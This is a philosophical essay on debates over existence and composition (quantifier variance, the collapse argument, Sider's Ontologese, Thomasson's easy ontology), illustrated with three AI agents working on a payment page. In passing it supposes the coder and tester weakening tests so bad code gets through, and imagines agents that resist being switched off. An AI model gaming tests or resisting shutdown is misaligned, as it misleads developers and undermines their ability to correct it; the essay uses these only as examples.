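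Hirsch has reservations even about the partless things that nihilists accept. The dispute he considers verbal is between people who agree that partless things exist but disagree about whether anything else does. He does not claim that it is a verbal question whether partless things exist at all. We have treated the agents as partless, but real agents run on hardware. If matter could be divided without end, the nihilist would have no smallest things to refer to when she translated a sentence about a computer.

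Hirsch exempts ethics for a different reason. Peter Singer has argued that people should sacrifice far more for strangers than most of them think. Hirsch says, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that questions of value "cannot be resolved by appeal to ordinary English usage", because Singer and his opponents differ in their attitudes. Two people who agree about everything a group of agents did may likewise have a real disagreement about whether anyone ought to answer for it. Eklund wonders, however, whether Hirsch can exempt ethics without adopting a theory on which the meaning of moral words depends more on the attitudes they express than on what they describe.

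### When a whole has something its members do not fix

Translation into Nihilese works as long as everything that speakers of Universalese say about a collective depends on its members and their relations. Sud and Manley describe one way this could fail. Suppose the planner, the coder and the tester form a swarm, Alpha, on Monday, stop, and on Friday form what we regard as a different swarm, Beta. Someone might think that the agents could have worked on one day only, and that their swarm that day could have been either Alpha or Beta, even though every message would have been the same. "Alpha exists" would then be true in one of these cases and false in the other. No sentence of Nihilese is true in only one of them, because the agents do the same things in both.

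Sud and Manley suggest replying that if the question of whether there is a swarm is shallow, the question of which swarm it would have been may be just as shallow. This reply is plausible here, since the supposed difference between Alpha and Beta does not affect what happens to anyone.

Claims about experience are harder to translate. Suppose a speaker of Universalese says "There is a collective that is in pain" and adds that none of its members is. A speaker of Nihilese can't translate this as "Some agents are in pain", because that is false. They might try "Some agents together are in pain", on the model of "Some agents together wrote the program". But we can explain how agents write a program together by saying what each contributed, and it is not clear what would count as contributing to a pain that no contributor feels.

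In two imagined circumstances, the same agents run on the same machines and exchange the same messages, but the collective is in pain in one and feels nothing in the other. The sentence "The collective is in pain" is true in only one of them, while every sentence about the agents and their relations has the same truth value in both. If both circumstances are possible, the sentence about the collective has no counterpart in Nihilese, so the languages are not equivalent and strong variance gives no reason to think the dispute empty.

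Hirsch does not discuss the experiences of collectives, but a footnote in his 2005 paper deals with a similar case. Dualists about the mind hold that mental states are neither states of the brain nor definable by what they do. Hirsch thinks their opponents cannot give "even the roughest sketch" of an interpretation on which dualists are right, and he offers their disagreement as an example of a metaphysical dispute that is not verbal.

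The two circumstances may not both be possible. Many philosophers think that the mental supervenes on the physical. *Numbers, Minds, Bodies* (1998) defines this as the thesis that possible worlds that are physical duplicates are also mental duplicates. If the thesis is true, agents that are physically alike in every respect, in worlds that are otherwise alike, cannot differ in whether they make up something in pain. There might then be some form of organisation, perhaps a very complicated one, that a collective's members have exactly when the collective is in pain. "Some agents are organised in that way" would be the missing counterpart.

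This rescue has a drawback if the link between organisation and pain is what philosophers call brute emergence, where the physical facts necessarily give rise to pain but nobody could work this out from the concepts involved. The two sentences would be true in the same circumstances, so the languages could still be equivalent by Hirsch and Warren's definition. But a speaker of Nihilese could not find the counterpart by working out which sentences follow from which, as she could with Dublin and Virginia. Even if someone gave her the counterpart, she could accept it as true and still wonder whether anything was in pain.

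The nihilist could also accept that several agents can have an experience together although no single thing has it. "Some agents together are in pain" would then be a good sentence of Nihilese, and it could match the sentence about the collective even if pain did not depend on organisation. If she instead thinks every pain must belong to a single subject, she will deny that there is any pain in the case described, and the universalist who affirms it will disagree with her about whether something is suffering.

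## Two meanings of "exists" in one language: objections to quantifier variance

Hirsch assigns the universalist's "there is" and the nihilist's "there is" to separate communities. Several objections to his view start from one person who learns both meanings. Suppose the developer who runs the planner, the coder and the tester writes ∃₁ for "there is" as the universalist means it and ∃₂ for "there is" as the nihilist means it. Let T(x) mean "x is made up of the planner, the coder and the tester". If the two meanings differ as Hirsch thinks, she should be able to accept ∃₁x T(x) and deny ∃₂x T(x) at the same time.

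### The collapse argument

She can't do this if both symbols obey the two rules by which Hirsch and Warren identify a quantifier. The introduction rule takes us from "a is F" to "there is an F", and the elimination rule takes us from "there is an F" to any conclusion that follows from "a is F" alone and does not mention a. The proof then takes four lines:

1. ∃₁x T(x). This is the universalist's claim and the only premise.
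2. T(a). We suppose, for the sake of argument, that a is such a thing.
3. ∃₂x T(x). This follows from line 2 by the introduction rule for ∃₂.
4. ∃₂x T(x). The elimination rule for ∃₁ lets us draw this conclusion from line 1 alone and drop the supposition about a.

The universalist's claim therefore implies the sentence that the nihilist denies. If we swap the subscripts, the same four lines lead from ∃₂ to ∃₁. Nothing in the proof depends on what T means, so the two symbols are interchangeable for every predicate. Philosophers call this the collapse argument, because the two supposed meanings collapse into one.

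The developer may write line 2 even if, in the nihilist's sense, there is nothing for a to name, because line 2 is only a supposition. As Rossberg (2008) points out in *On the Logic of Quantifier Variance*, someone who wants to prove that Bob is not a centaur may begin by supposing that he is, even though there are no centaurs.

The proof dates from 1982, before the dispute about Hirsch, when J. H. Harris showed that any two logical symbols with the same introduction and elimination rules are interchangeable. For example, if we had two symbols for "or", "the coder erred or₁ the tester erred" would imply "the coder erred or₂ the tester erred", because the sentence with or₂ follows from "the coder erred" and from "the tester erred". In 2009, Bob Hale and Crispin Wright, who defend a theory of numbers that goes back to Gottlob Frege, used Harris's technique against quantifier variance.

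Rossberg thinks that Hirsch has no good way out, because Hirsch holds that "the formal principles of quantificational logic will be unaltered" when we move from one language to another. If Hirsch gave this up, Rossberg argues, he would have to find another explanation of how we recognise the other community's expression as one for existence, without appealing to a privileged language that contains the real "there is".

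The developer could give each symbol its own stock of names, so that the introduction rule for ∃₂ does not apply to a and the proof stops at line 3. Rossberg objects that ∃₂ then becomes a mere restriction of ∃₁, and that we could define a super-quantifier that ranges over everything any of her quantifiers ranges over. This super-quantifier would look very much like the privileged quantifier that Hirsch says does not exist.

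Jason Turner proposed a similar remedy while defending a different view, that there are several ways of being. His introduction rule requires an extra premise, so to infer ∃₂x T(x) from T(a), the developer would also need ∃₂x (x = a), which the nihilist denies. Eklund (2021), in *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance*, thinks this is clearly right for Turner's purposes, because each of Turner's quantifiers covers only the things that have one way of being. The remedy is more awkward for Hirsch, since his universalist and his nihilist both mean to speak about everything.

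### In which language does the proof take place?

Jared Warren's 2015 reply does not challenge the rules. As Eklund presents it, Warren objects that line 1 is a sentence of Universalese and line 3 a sentence of Nihilese, so it is unclear in which language anyone could carry out the proof. A speaker of Nihilese can report that "there is something made up of the planner, the coder and the tester" is true in Universalese without asserting that sentence, just as we can report that "A glass is a cup" is true in the language of Hirsch's imagined community without calling a glass a cup.

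Our developer, who uses both symbols, speaks a third language. If both symbols obey the full rules in that language, they collapse. But Warren holds that adding the universalist's rules to Nihilese changes the language, so this collapse does not refute the existence of Nihilese as its own speakers use it. Eklund agrees that the collapse does not immediately refute it. But he finds it rather natural, though far from obviously true, to think that if two meanings are possible, one language could contain a word for each.

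Warren prefers a different translation of Universalese into Nihilese, one that uses plurals. A speaker of Nihilese can translate line 1 as "there are some agents that are the planner, the coder and the tester". Line 2 then becomes "they are the planner, the coder and the tester", where "they" refers to several agents. The introduction rule for the nihilist's "there is something" applies to one thing at a time, so line 3 does not follow.

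Eklund thinks this saves less than Warren wanted. The speaker of Nihilese who translates in the plural has discovered people who say "there is something" where she would say "there are some agents", but not a second unrestricted quantifier over single things. Eklund's weak thesis is that there are languages in which the universalist's and the nihilist's characteristic sentences come out true. His strong thesis adds that both languages contain genuine unrestricted quantifiers with different meanings. (This is a different distinction from Hirsch and Warren's modest and strong variance, which differ over whether any of the languages is metaphysically better.) The plural translation supports only the weak thesis. If the developer speaks Universalese instead, she seems to have to treat the nihilist's quantifier as restricted, which doesn't support the strong thesis either.

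Eklund finds that Hirsch's own definitions of quantifier variance consistently suggest the weak thesis. The collapse argument has much less force against that thesis, because someone who accepts nothing stronger has no immediate reason to grant that both expressions obey the same rules.

### Dorr's argument about meanings

In 2014 Cian Dorr avoided mixing languages by arguing in a single language about the meanings of the two quantifiers. In *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance*, Sider (2023) sets out the argument and answers it on the variantist's behalf, although he himself rejects Hirsch's deflationism.

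Dorr calls the meaning of a predicate a concept and the meaning of a sentence a proposition. The meaning of "there is" is then a function that takes a concept and returns a proposition. In English it takes the concept of being a chair to the proposition that there is a chair. Let c be the concept of being made up of our three agents, and let U and N be the functions that "there is" expresses in the universalist and nihilist communities. When universalists say "there is something made up of the planner, the coder and the tester", they express U(c), and when nihilists say it, they express N(c).

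Dorr also needs to turn a proposition p into a concept. He uses Exp(p), the concept of being such that p is true. For any quantifier meaning Q, the two rules become:

- Q obeys the introduction rule if every concept c entails Exp(Q(c)).
- Q obeys the elimination rule if Q(c) entails p whenever c entails Exp(p).

If N obeys the introduction rule, c entails Exp(N(c)). If U also obeys the elimination rule, U(c) entails N(c). Exchanging U and N in this argument shows that N(c) entails U(c). So the two propositions entail each other, although U(c) should be true and N(c) false.

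Whether this works depends on what it means for one concept to entail another. Suppose that c entails d when, necessarily, everything that is c is d. "Everything" is also a quantifier, so the two communities mean different things by "entails". In Nihilese, nothing could be made up of agents, so a speaker of Nihilese must accept as vacuously true that, necessarily, everything made up of the three agents is such that 2 + 2 = 5. If U satisfied the elimination rule in her sense of "entails", U(c) would entail that 2 + 2 = 5. But U(c) is true and 2 + 2 is not 5, so U does not satisfy the rule in her sense, and the proof fails when she states it. Sider gives this argument for a language in which only partless things and living things exist, but it also works for Nihilese.

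Dorr considered definitions of entailment that do not mention "everything", so "entails" could mean the same in every language. If it does, Sider advises the variantist to deny that N obeys the introduction rule. On the simplest of these definitions, c entails d when c is the same concept as the conjunction of c and d. A universalist can truly say in her own language that something is made up of the three agents and is not such that N(c) is true, because N(c) is false. If something has one concept but lacks another, the first does not entail the second. So c does not entail Exp(N(c)), and since "entails" means the same to everyone, the nihilist must agree.

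The nihilist can agree without giving up any inference that she actually makes. Speakers typically infer "something is F" from sentences like "a is F" or "this is F", but a speaker of Nihilese never accepts "a is made up of the planner, the coder and the tester", whatever a may be. Her inferences only require that N(d) be true whenever some thing, in her sense of "thing", has the concept d. Sider calls this weaker rule ontic introduction. It also partly meets Rossberg's demand, because we can recognise her expression as one for existence from the reasoning it supports within her own language.

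Sider admits that this reply assumes quantifier variance, but he thinks defenders of a view may explain why they would expect an objector's premise to be false. He also describes what the disagreement over entailment consists in without relying on the universalist's vocabulary. A nihilist can say that there are some agents arranged in a certain way, although in her sense there is nothing they make up. Sider also speaks of one "portion of reality" having the concept c, but only as a picture, since saying that there are portions of reality seems already to say that there are things of that kind.

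The reply is awkward for anyone who thinks all the languages are equal, because on Sider's account exactly one quantifier meaning obeys both rules in full. It belongs to the largest language, whose speakers accept every sum and accept that lasting things have parts that exist at different times. Sider answers that this quantifier is special only because it is as sensitive as possible to how the basic things are arranged. He thinks it is a separate question which quantifier we should use to ask what really exists.

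A variantist could also reject Dorr's rules altogether. Her thesis is about how a community's use of "there is" gives the expression a function in that community's language. Dorr's rules require each quantifier to behave well with concepts from every language, and that use may not guarantee this.

Sider's reply suits sums of agents better than swarms as people usually speak of them. He points out that agreements and marriages are not localised enough to be identified with any portion of reality. A swarm that survives the replacement of all its agents and hardware may be more like a marriage than a sum. Sider suggests that languages that differ over things of this sort may each have their own stock of concepts. The nihilist's function N would then be undefined for the universalist's concept of a swarm, and Dorr's argument could not start.

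### What the nihilist can say about "Trio"

Eklund and John Hawthorne each raised another objection. According to a theory of truth that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, "Trio is a collective" is true only if "Trio" refers to something and "is a collective" applies to it. A speaker of Nihilese grants that this sentence is true in Universalese, where "Trio" names what the three agents make up. If she says that "Trio" refers to the thing made up of the three agents, she has admitted that there is such a thing. If she says that it refers to nothing, then by Tarski's theory the sentence is not true.

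Eklund notes that this is one way to repair the collapse argument. Warren had objected to a proof that moved from one language to another without explanation. Here the developer starts in Universalese with "Trio is a collective", moves to Nihilese and says that this sentence is true in Universalese, and concludes that there is something to which the predicate "is a collective" applies. If she may then drop the quotation marks from the predicate, she can conclude "there is a collective" in Nihilese.

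Hirsch and Warren restate the objection as an argument against nihilism. We can acknowledge that Universalese is possible. Supposedly, we can do this only if we can give a Tarskian semantics for it, assigning a referent to each name and a range of things to each predicate, and nobody can do that in Nihilese. Our own language is therefore not Nihilese, and nihilism is not true. This alone would not refute Hirsch, who also thinks nihilism is false in English. But if the argument works, it implies that our language must be as "big" as any language we can understand, which conflicts with what modest variance often requires.

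According to Eklund, *Quantifier Variance and the Demand for a Semantics* (Hirsch and Warren 2019) replies that a speaker of the smaller language can give a Tarskian semantics after all, by choosing referents from among the things she already accepts. For instance, a nihilist who accepts sets could let "Trio" refer to the set of the planner, the coder and the tester, and let "is a collective" apply to sets of two or more agents. "Trio is a collective" then comes out true, as it should.

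An opponent may object that speakers of Universalese do not mean a set when they say "Trio". Hirsch and Warren consider several stricter demands that such an opponent might make on a semantics for Universalese. The first is that it supply a synonym for each word, which they find implausibly strong. The second is that it be simple and natural, but they think that the only semantics one language allows for another may be complicated. The third is that it use the one true relation of reference. They reject this too, because two communities with different concepts of existence will also have different concepts of reference: "as goes existence so goes reference." Hirsch and Warren think it is enough to understand in which circumstances the other community's sentences are true.

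Eklund still objects that if the nihilist takes "Trio" to refer to a set she already accepts, she has made sense of Universalese only by treating it as no bigger than her own language. But if she says instead that there are things in the range of the universalist's quantifier that are missing from hers, she refutes herself, because in saying "there are things" she quantifies over them. She can still call Universalese bigger if she means only that its speakers accept more sentences that look like existence claims. Eklund adds that even if the two communities have different concepts of reference, one of these concepts might be privileged.

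Translation gets harder for the nihilist with statements about what is possible. She can truly say "there could have been exactly two things". In Universalese this sentence is false, because two things would always make up a third. Rossberg allows that "there could have been exactly two partless things" would work as a translation, but he sees no guarantee that there is always such a substitute. He imagines a world of endlessly divisible matter in which someone asserts that there is a fusion of 2^ℵ₀ separate red pieces, as many as there are points on a line. He doubts that any sentence of ordinary English is true in exactly the same circumstances.

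How much a variantist loses here depends on what she wanted from her theory. Eklund imagines three philosophers. The first only wants to show that some disputes about existence are verbal, and can do so if the disputants in fact use "there is" differently, whether or not both meanings are quantifier meanings. The second holds that there are many quantifiers, all equally apt for describing the world. She needs the strong thesis, against which the collapse argument is strongest. The third holds that people could describe the world equally well in languages without our concept of existence. For example, a log of the payment project might record what happened on which machine without using anything like "there is". She needs only the weak thesis, and her view seems just as deflating, since questions of existence lose their importance if we can do without them. Eklund used to favour the second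 view but now leans towards the third.

### Does one meaning match the world best?

Someone could accept all these languages and still believe that one of them is the right one for ontology, as Sider does in *Ontological Realism*. He thinks it is easy to find different meanings that obey the logician's rules. Imagine a man who has an opinion on everything and believes that robots are stealing his luggage. His beliefs are perfectly consistent and closed under logic. If we read every sentence as beginning with "according to this man", the rules of quantifier logic still take us from truths to truths. (The collapse argument does not rule this out, because the interpretation changes the meanings of names and predicates too.) For Sider, the interesting question is therefore whether one of the many candidate meanings matches the world better than the others.

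Sider uses the words "grue" and "bleen" to explain what he means by a match with predicates. "Grue" applies to things that are green before some future date and blue after it, and "bleen" to things that are blue before that date and green after it. A community could describe the world truly with these words, but Sider thinks its members would miss something, because their words would not group things the way the things really go together. A more serious example comes from physics. Hans Reichenbach held that it is a matter of convention whether we describe spacetime as curved or as flat with forces that distort everything in it. Sider thinks there is a fact about which description gives the real structure of spacetime.

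Sider extends this idea to logical words. On his view, cases in which something is human and cases in which something is in North America have a real feature in common, which is that something is a certain way. "There is" marks this feature, as "electron" marks what electrons have in common. His main argument is that we should believe in as much structure as our best theories require. Every serious theory, from physics to folk beliefs, uses quantifiers, and he takes the success of these theories as evidence, though not conclusive, that quantifiers correspond to something in the world.

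This argument supports the claim that we need a quantifier better than it supports the claim that one quantifier is best. Speakers of Universalese and Nihilese both say "there is", and either community could make the same predictions in physics. Sider answers that success with a word suggests that it has a single natural meaning, as the success of particle physics suggests for "electron". But physicists would presumably have noticed if "electron" covered two sorts of particle that behaved differently, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would similarly distinguish the universalist's "there is" from the nihilist's.

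If there is a best meaning, the disputants may already share it. Sider follows David Lewis in thinking that what a word means depends partly on how people use it and partly on which candidate meanings are natural, so a word can have a natural meaning that fits its usage imperfectly. If usage counts for more, and the universalist and the nihilist do mean different things by the English expression, Sider proposes that they replace it with ∃ in a new language, Ontologese. They stipulate that ∃ obeys the usual rules, that ordinary remarks about tables and teams do not count towards its meaning, and that it has whatever highly natural meaning satisfies these conditions. They can then resume their argument without its being verbal. This works only if there is such a meaning, since a stipulation cannot create one.

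Sider also calls Hirsch's proposed translations "hostile", since neither party accepts them. If two people disagree over whether geese live by the bank because one means a river bank and the other a financial one, they will welcome the clarification and stop disagreeing. But the nihilist and the universalist would both deny that the universalist means by "there is one thing" only what the nihilist means by "there are several agents". Sider grants that this does not refute the deflationist, who can say that the disputants are trying to ask a question that does not exist.

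Sider accepts that there are languages in which "there is" has other meanings, so he and Hirsch disagree about whether one of these meanings is better than the rest. According to *Quantifier Variance, Intensionality, and Metaphysical Merit* (2015), Hirsch holds that two languages have equal metaphysical merit if their speakers can express the same possibilities. By that standard, a language gains no merit from having a supposedly more natural quantifier. Hirsch also writes, as quoted by Rossberg, that there is "no point in trying to hold onto language-shaped facts" once we accept quantifier variance. If facts are not divided into things, there is no division for one quantifier to match better than another.

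By Hirsch's standard, however, a language with "grue" and "bleen" seems as good as English, because its speakers can mention the date to express everything we can. Sider finds this unbelievable. A variantist can avoid this result by granting that "green" groups things better than "grue" does while denying that any quantifier has a similar advantage. Sider considers this one of the more plausible alternatives to his own position but argues that it is "just more metaphysics", since neither observation nor reflection on the meanings of words could establish that the world lacks quantificational structure. In a later paper, he makes the point more gently, calling quantifier variance deflationary metaphysics, a substantive claim that would eliminate certain other questions.

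This argument leaves the two sides closer than they first appear. Hirsch cannot present his view as what remains when we stop doing metaphysics, and Sider has no independent test of which quantifier is best.

### The three agents in Ontologese

If Sider is right, whether the planner, the coder and the tester make up a further thing does not depend on how anyone talks. In his 2023 paper he says that if there are no sets, he accepts nihilism when "there is" has its distinguished meaning. He also agrees with Hirsch that it would be a mistake to interpret ordinary speakers as saying something false when they say "there are chairs". So "there is a team of agents working on the payment page" could be true in English but false in Ontologese.

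In Ontologese, the planner would not exist either, since there would be no computer for it to run on. Anyone who relies on Sider's nihilism to deny that the collective exists, but still speaks of the individual agents, has to explain why she uses Ontologese for the collective and ordinary English for the agents.

The agents would do the same things whichever answer is correct. Suppose that the coder and the tester weaken the tests so that bad code gets through. A universalist who speaks Ontologese may report that a thing made up of the two weakened the tests, while a nihilist reports that the two agents did so together. One of them is wrong about what there is, but they agree about which agent changed which test, which messages the agents exchanged beforehand, and what will probably happen if the developer replaces the tester. Sider himself remarks that the main positions in the dispute seem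 to fit all the observations, so the choice between them rests on considerations such as simplicity. The developer can't use a failure report to find out who is right, and she doesn't need to know that to write one.

The answer could matter to her if a collective could be in pain even though no facts about its members settle whether it is. On Sider's view, whether such a subject exists would be a question of fact, but he offers no way to detect one from the agents' behaviour.

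## A committee and a pair of gloves: Thomasson's easy arguments

Sider wants ontologists to ask their questions in a special language. Thomasson thinks ordinary English is good enough, and she illustrates this with "the worst magic trick in the world", in which a magician puts a right glove and a left glove into a hat, says "Shazam!" and takes out a pair of gloves. In a similar example, someone at a department meeting nominates three colleagues as the new climate committee, and once they accept, the department has a climate committee.

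Neither trick is impressive, because a pair of gloves requires only two matching gloves, and a committee of this sort requires only members appointed by the right people. Thomasson says it would be false to claim that no pair of gloves came out of the hat, or that the department still has no climate committee.

### The rule for "exists"

Both examples follow Thomasson's rule that things of a kind exist if and only if the application conditions of the word for that kind hold. In the version from her 2015 book *Ontology Made Easy*, which Eklund quotes in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these are the conditions that speakers actually associate with the word.

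According to *Make Ontology Easy Again*, another review of the book, application conditions need not be statable and may depend partly on experts and on the world. Most of us can use the word "virus", for example, although only a biologist could say exactly what counts as one. The conditions also differ among words for groups. A declaration by the right body may be enough for a college committee, but some groups require a vote or a constitutional amendment, and others require people to have lived and struggled together for years.

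The word "actually" keeps existence from depending on whether anyone is speaking. Dinosaurs existed before there was a word for them, because the conditions we now associate with "dinosaur" already held.

With this rule, a short argument leads from an undisputed fact to an existence claim:

1. Fact: the department, acting within its powers, appointed three colleagues to report to it jointly, and they accepted.
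2. Truth about meaning: if a department, acting within its powers, appoints several people to report to it jointly and they accept, then there is a committee.
3. Conclusion: there is a committee.

In *Easy Ontology*, Thomasson gives arguments of this form for the existence of things that philosophers find more puzzling, such as numbers. If there are two cups on the table, then the number of cups on the table is two, so there is a number. The middle step sounds redundant after the first, and defenders of easy arguments take this as a sign that the meanings of the words link the two statements. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer points out that someone who said "Lassie is a dog, and it is true that Lassie is a dog" would seem to be repeating herself pretentiously.

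Thomasson extended the method to tables. Nihilists grant that there are "particles arranged tablewise", and they mean this phrase to cover everything ordinary speakers require of a table, such as its shape, its function and perhaps somebody's intentions, except that there be one object with many parts. Thomasson argues that anyone who has mastered both this phrase and the word "table" may infer that there is a table. Schiffer had called the things that easy arguments introduce "lightweight", but Thomasson thinks that tables, numbers and committees all exist in the only intelligible sense.

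### Two uses of "object"

It still sounds odd to say that a new object came into existence at the department meeting. Thomasson explains this by distinguishing two uses of "object". Sometimes it is a covering word, which applies to anything that a more specific kind word applies to. In this sense a glove, a pair of gloves and a committee are all objects. But people also use "object" as a kind word for things that are cohesive, occupy one region and can move independently. No new object of that sort appeared at the meeting, so the claim sounds absurd to anyone who hears the word that way, even though the committee exists.

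If "team" applies to the planner, the coder and the tester, they make up an object in the covering sense but not in the narrow sense, since the coder runs in Dublin, the tester in Virginia, and nothing holds them together. The universalist and the nihilist may insist that they mean neither sense and are only asking whether the agents make up some thing. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary of the 2009 paper *Answerable and Unanswerable Questions*, Thomasson holds that some ontologists use "thing" and "object" in a way that leaves them without application conditions. There is then no way to determine whether their claims are true.

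### Magic and needless entities

Several philosophers have found it suspicious that people could create groups by talking. John Searle wrote that the creation of institutional facts seems to involve a conjuring trick. Nikk Effingham imagined churchgoers who form a football team by verbal agreement, and objected that only wizards and warlocks bring things into existence by uttering a few phrases.

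Thomasson replies that words alone are rarely enough to create a group. The person who appoints a committee needs the authority to do so, which depends on a good deal of social background. When a declaration does create a committee, it is because nothing more is needed for the word "committee" to apply, just as nothing more than two matching gloves is needed for "pair of gloves" to apply.

The other common objection is that accepting groups adds too many things to our list of what exists. Effingham avoided this by identifying groups with complicated sets of possible worlds, times and individuals, which most ontologists already accept. The drawback, as he acknowledged, is that he belongs to one group with Tony Blair and to another with Genghis Khan and his sons.

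Thomasson thinks the worry about bloat is a mistake. A physicist who explains her data with one new particle instead of two makes a smaller claim about the world. Someone who accepts the people, the meeting, the nomination and the acceptance but denies that there is a committee does not make a smaller claim, because she has only refused to use a word. Thomasson adds that even if social scientists turn out not to need groups in their explanations, this would be little reason to deny that groups exist. But her reply assumes that, given what "committee" means, the facts about the meeting guarantee that there is a committee, and a nihilist disputes this.

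### "Team" and "AI collective"

The easy argument for the three agents is as follows:

1. Fact: the planner, the coder and the tester are working together on the payment page, each in its own role.
2. Truth about meaning: if several agents are working together on one task, each in its own role, then there is a team.
3. Conclusion: there is a team.

We can confirm the first premise from the log. The second depends on how people use "team". The conclusion follows for people who already speak of teams of agents, since they have extended the word to programs. Others might object that programs cannot be a team, since Thomasson's own examples are groups of people. The engineer who reserves "team" for agents that adjust their plans to one another can also check the log, and she will probably be satisfied, since the coder revises its work whenever the tester reports a failure.

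A nihilist might accept the conclusion as a plural description of the agents. Whether this is adequate depends on more than the application conditions, because Thomasson also requires a new kind word to come with rules for when we have the same thing again and when we have two different things. Groups of people can survive a change of members, and the same people can form two groups, such as the deacons of a church and the local Better Business Bureau. If speakers apply similar rules to agents, a team can outlast the replacement of its tester, and the same three agents can form both the payment team and the crew that handles emergencies. In that case the team can't just be the three agents.

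"AI collective" is different, because ordinary use has not given it settled conditions. Thomasson says the same of "social group", a term people seldom use in daily life, though they often talk about clubs, courts and families. She calls it a technical term and says we may largely set its conditions ourselves, depending on what we want the concept for.

The loose sense of the term, a group of interacting agents that people speak of as one thing, leaves open how much interaction is required and whether it is enough for one person to speak this way. The table applies four stricter proposals to three cases. The last adapts the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of social groups, according to which people form a group by openly committing to a shared goal on condition that the others do so too. We assume that a developer gave the three agents their roles and that the agents made no commitments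 to one another.

| Proposed condition for "AI collective" | The planner, the coder and the tester | The planner and a courier's agent, after one automated greeting | The planner, the coder and an airline's booking agent that neither has contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two or more agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents each of which has exchanged a message with another of them | Yes | Yes | No |
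| Agents with roles in one task | Yes | No | No |
| Agents that have openly committed themselves to one goal if the others do so too | No | No | No |

Reading the log more closely would not show which row is correct. But once someone chooses a row, the log determines the answers, and we can tell whether there is an AI collective as easily as whether there is a committee. None of these conditions mentions what the collective wants, so an argument that uses them cannot show that the collective has goals.

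Easy questions also depend on conditions that somebody can check. Suppose someone stipulates that "AI collective" applies only to agents that jointly make up something in pain. We might never find out whether any agents meet that condition. Thomasson (2020), in *Truthmakers and Easy Ontology*, allows for questions that nobody can answer. She originally claimed that conceptual or empirical work can answer all well-formed existence questions. After Katherine Hawley raised the example of worlds cut off from ours in space, time and causation, she limited the claim to questions that can be answered at all.

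### Is the linking premise true by meaning?

The nihilist will accept the log and reject the second premise, for the reason Sider gave about definitions of "table". She will accept only the weaker premise that if several agents work together and compose something, there is a team.

Thomasson's rule excludes this addition. It explains the existence of teams by the conditions for applying the word "team", so the existence of teams cannot be one of those conditions. Unless the nihilist means something further by "make up something", she has added no condition to check. If she does mean something further, for example that the agents' activities constitute a life, she can state it as a condition and we can check whether English speakers require it. They evidently don't require it of teams.

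The nihilist can reject the rule, or doubt, as Quine did, that any statement is true by its meaning alone. Thomasson answers that she doesn't need such statements. On her account, anyone who has mastered the rules for the words and knows the undisputed fact is entitled to draw the conclusion without further investigation.

Eklund thinks this answer concedes too much, because an entitlement can be overridden. Suppose someone who has proved reliable in philosophy tells you that there are no properties. You may then be entitled to believe that the house is red but not that it has the property of being red. If the entitlement to infer "there is a team" can be overridden in the same way, a good enough argument for nihilism could defeat it, and metaphysicians would again have to assess such arguments. Eklund adds that even an entitlement that hasn't been overridden doesn't guarantee a true conclusion.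 Thomasson has since questioned whether conceptual truths can be defeated in the way empirical claims can.

One argument that could defeat the entitlement concerns causes. If the combined work of the planner, the coder and the tester fully explains why the payment page went live, there seems to be nothing left for the team to cause. Thomasson addressed the same problem about baseballs and their particles in 2007. She argued that the claim that the baseball broke the window requires no more of the world than the claim that the particles did, so the two causes don't compete. Eklund objects that this is a claim about how two statements relate to the world, whereas she was supposed to need only claims about what speakers are entitled to infer.

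This seems to be the most serious difficulty for her view. She can either keep the modest claim about entitlement, which leaves the nihilist's arguments unanswered, or make the stronger claim that a team requires nothing beyond its members' cooperation, which the nihilist denies.

Jonathan Schaffer avoids the linking premise by treating the existence of such things as more certain than any philosopher's argument against them. That may work for tables, and perhaps for teams. It doesn't help with AI collectives, because nobody has fixed the conditions under which the term "AI collective" applies, so it can't be obvious that they exist.

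Brenner, in *Easy Ontology, Application Conditions and Infinite Regress*, asks how anyone could learn application conditions. If the conditions for "team" are stated in terms of agents and tasks, a learner first needs the conditions for "agent" and "task", which are stated in further terms, and so on without end or in a circle. Thomasson's view that conditions need not be statable offers a way out, since people learn some words when others point to examples. Eklund remarks that pointing poorly explains how we learn logical words, which many philosophers take to include "exists".

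### Rules for new words that go wrong

If we can prove that something exists from a rule of meaning, a badly chosen rule may let us prove too much. Schiffer invented the word "wishdate" to show this. By its rule, anyone who wishes for a date gets a wishdate, a person whom the wish brings into existence. An easy argument then leads from the fact that someone wished for a date to the conclusion that a new person exists.

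Other rules lead to contradictions. Under one such rule, for every description there is a property of fitting it. There is then a property of fitting the description "being a property that does not apply to itself". If this property applies to itself, it fits the description, so it doesn't apply to itself. If it doesn't apply to itself, it fits the description, so it does apply to itself.

Philosophers call this the bad company problem, because the rules that easy arguments rely on look much like rules that fail. Thomasson responds with requirements for introducing a word. Speakers must be able to learn it, and it must add no new empirical commitments, which means that anything it implies that speakers could already say in the old language must already follow from truths in that language. "Wishdate" fails because people could already say how many human beings there were, and the new rule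 implies a different number.

The requirement matters for technical terms such as "AI collective". Suppose somebody stipulates that agents form an AI collective whenever they exchange messages, and that an AI collective resists being switched off. A developer could then infer from a log of harmless messages that she will have trouble shutting the agents down. She could have stated that prediction without the new word, and nothing in the log supports it, so Thomasson's requirement rules out the definition. The developer would have to test the agents to find out whether they would resist.

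Eklund doubts that Thomasson can apply the requirement consistently. She uses it to explain why easy arguments don't prove that God exists, since God is supposed to have effects in the world. But we also think tables have effects. Thomasson could reply that whatever a table does, its particles already do together, so the word "table" leads to no new predictions. This reply depends on her claim that the table requires nothing more of the world than its particles do, which Eklund has already questioned.

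*Easy Ontology Made Easier* offers a different defense of easy arguments, suggesting that using our grasp of a concept is a reliable but fallible way to form beliefs, and that a reliably formed true belief is knowledge. If so, a few contradictory cases would not stop us from knowing that there are numbers. But once we admit that the method sometimes fails, the nihilist can claim that it fails for "team", and we need a reason to think otherwise.

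### Is this the question that metaphysicians dispute?

Many philosophers concede that easy arguments work in English but think they don't answer the real question. Stephen Yablo compares the linking premise to a rule in a children's game, such as the rule that wherever there is a pat of mud there is a pie. The conclusion would then be true only in the game. Thomasson replies that Yablo has to explain what it would be to use such words literally. If the agents' cooperation makes "there is a team" true only as a pretence, we need to know what would make it literally true.

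Thomas Hofweber distinguishes two uses of "there is". He thinks that "the number of bagels is two" merely draws attention to how many bagels there are, without referring to a number. The conclusion "there is a number" uses "there is" only to mark what follows from what, whereas metaphysicians use it to ask whether reality contains numbers. Even if he is right about numbers, "there is a team" is harder to treat as a mere change of emphasis when speakers go on to say that the team has a new tester.

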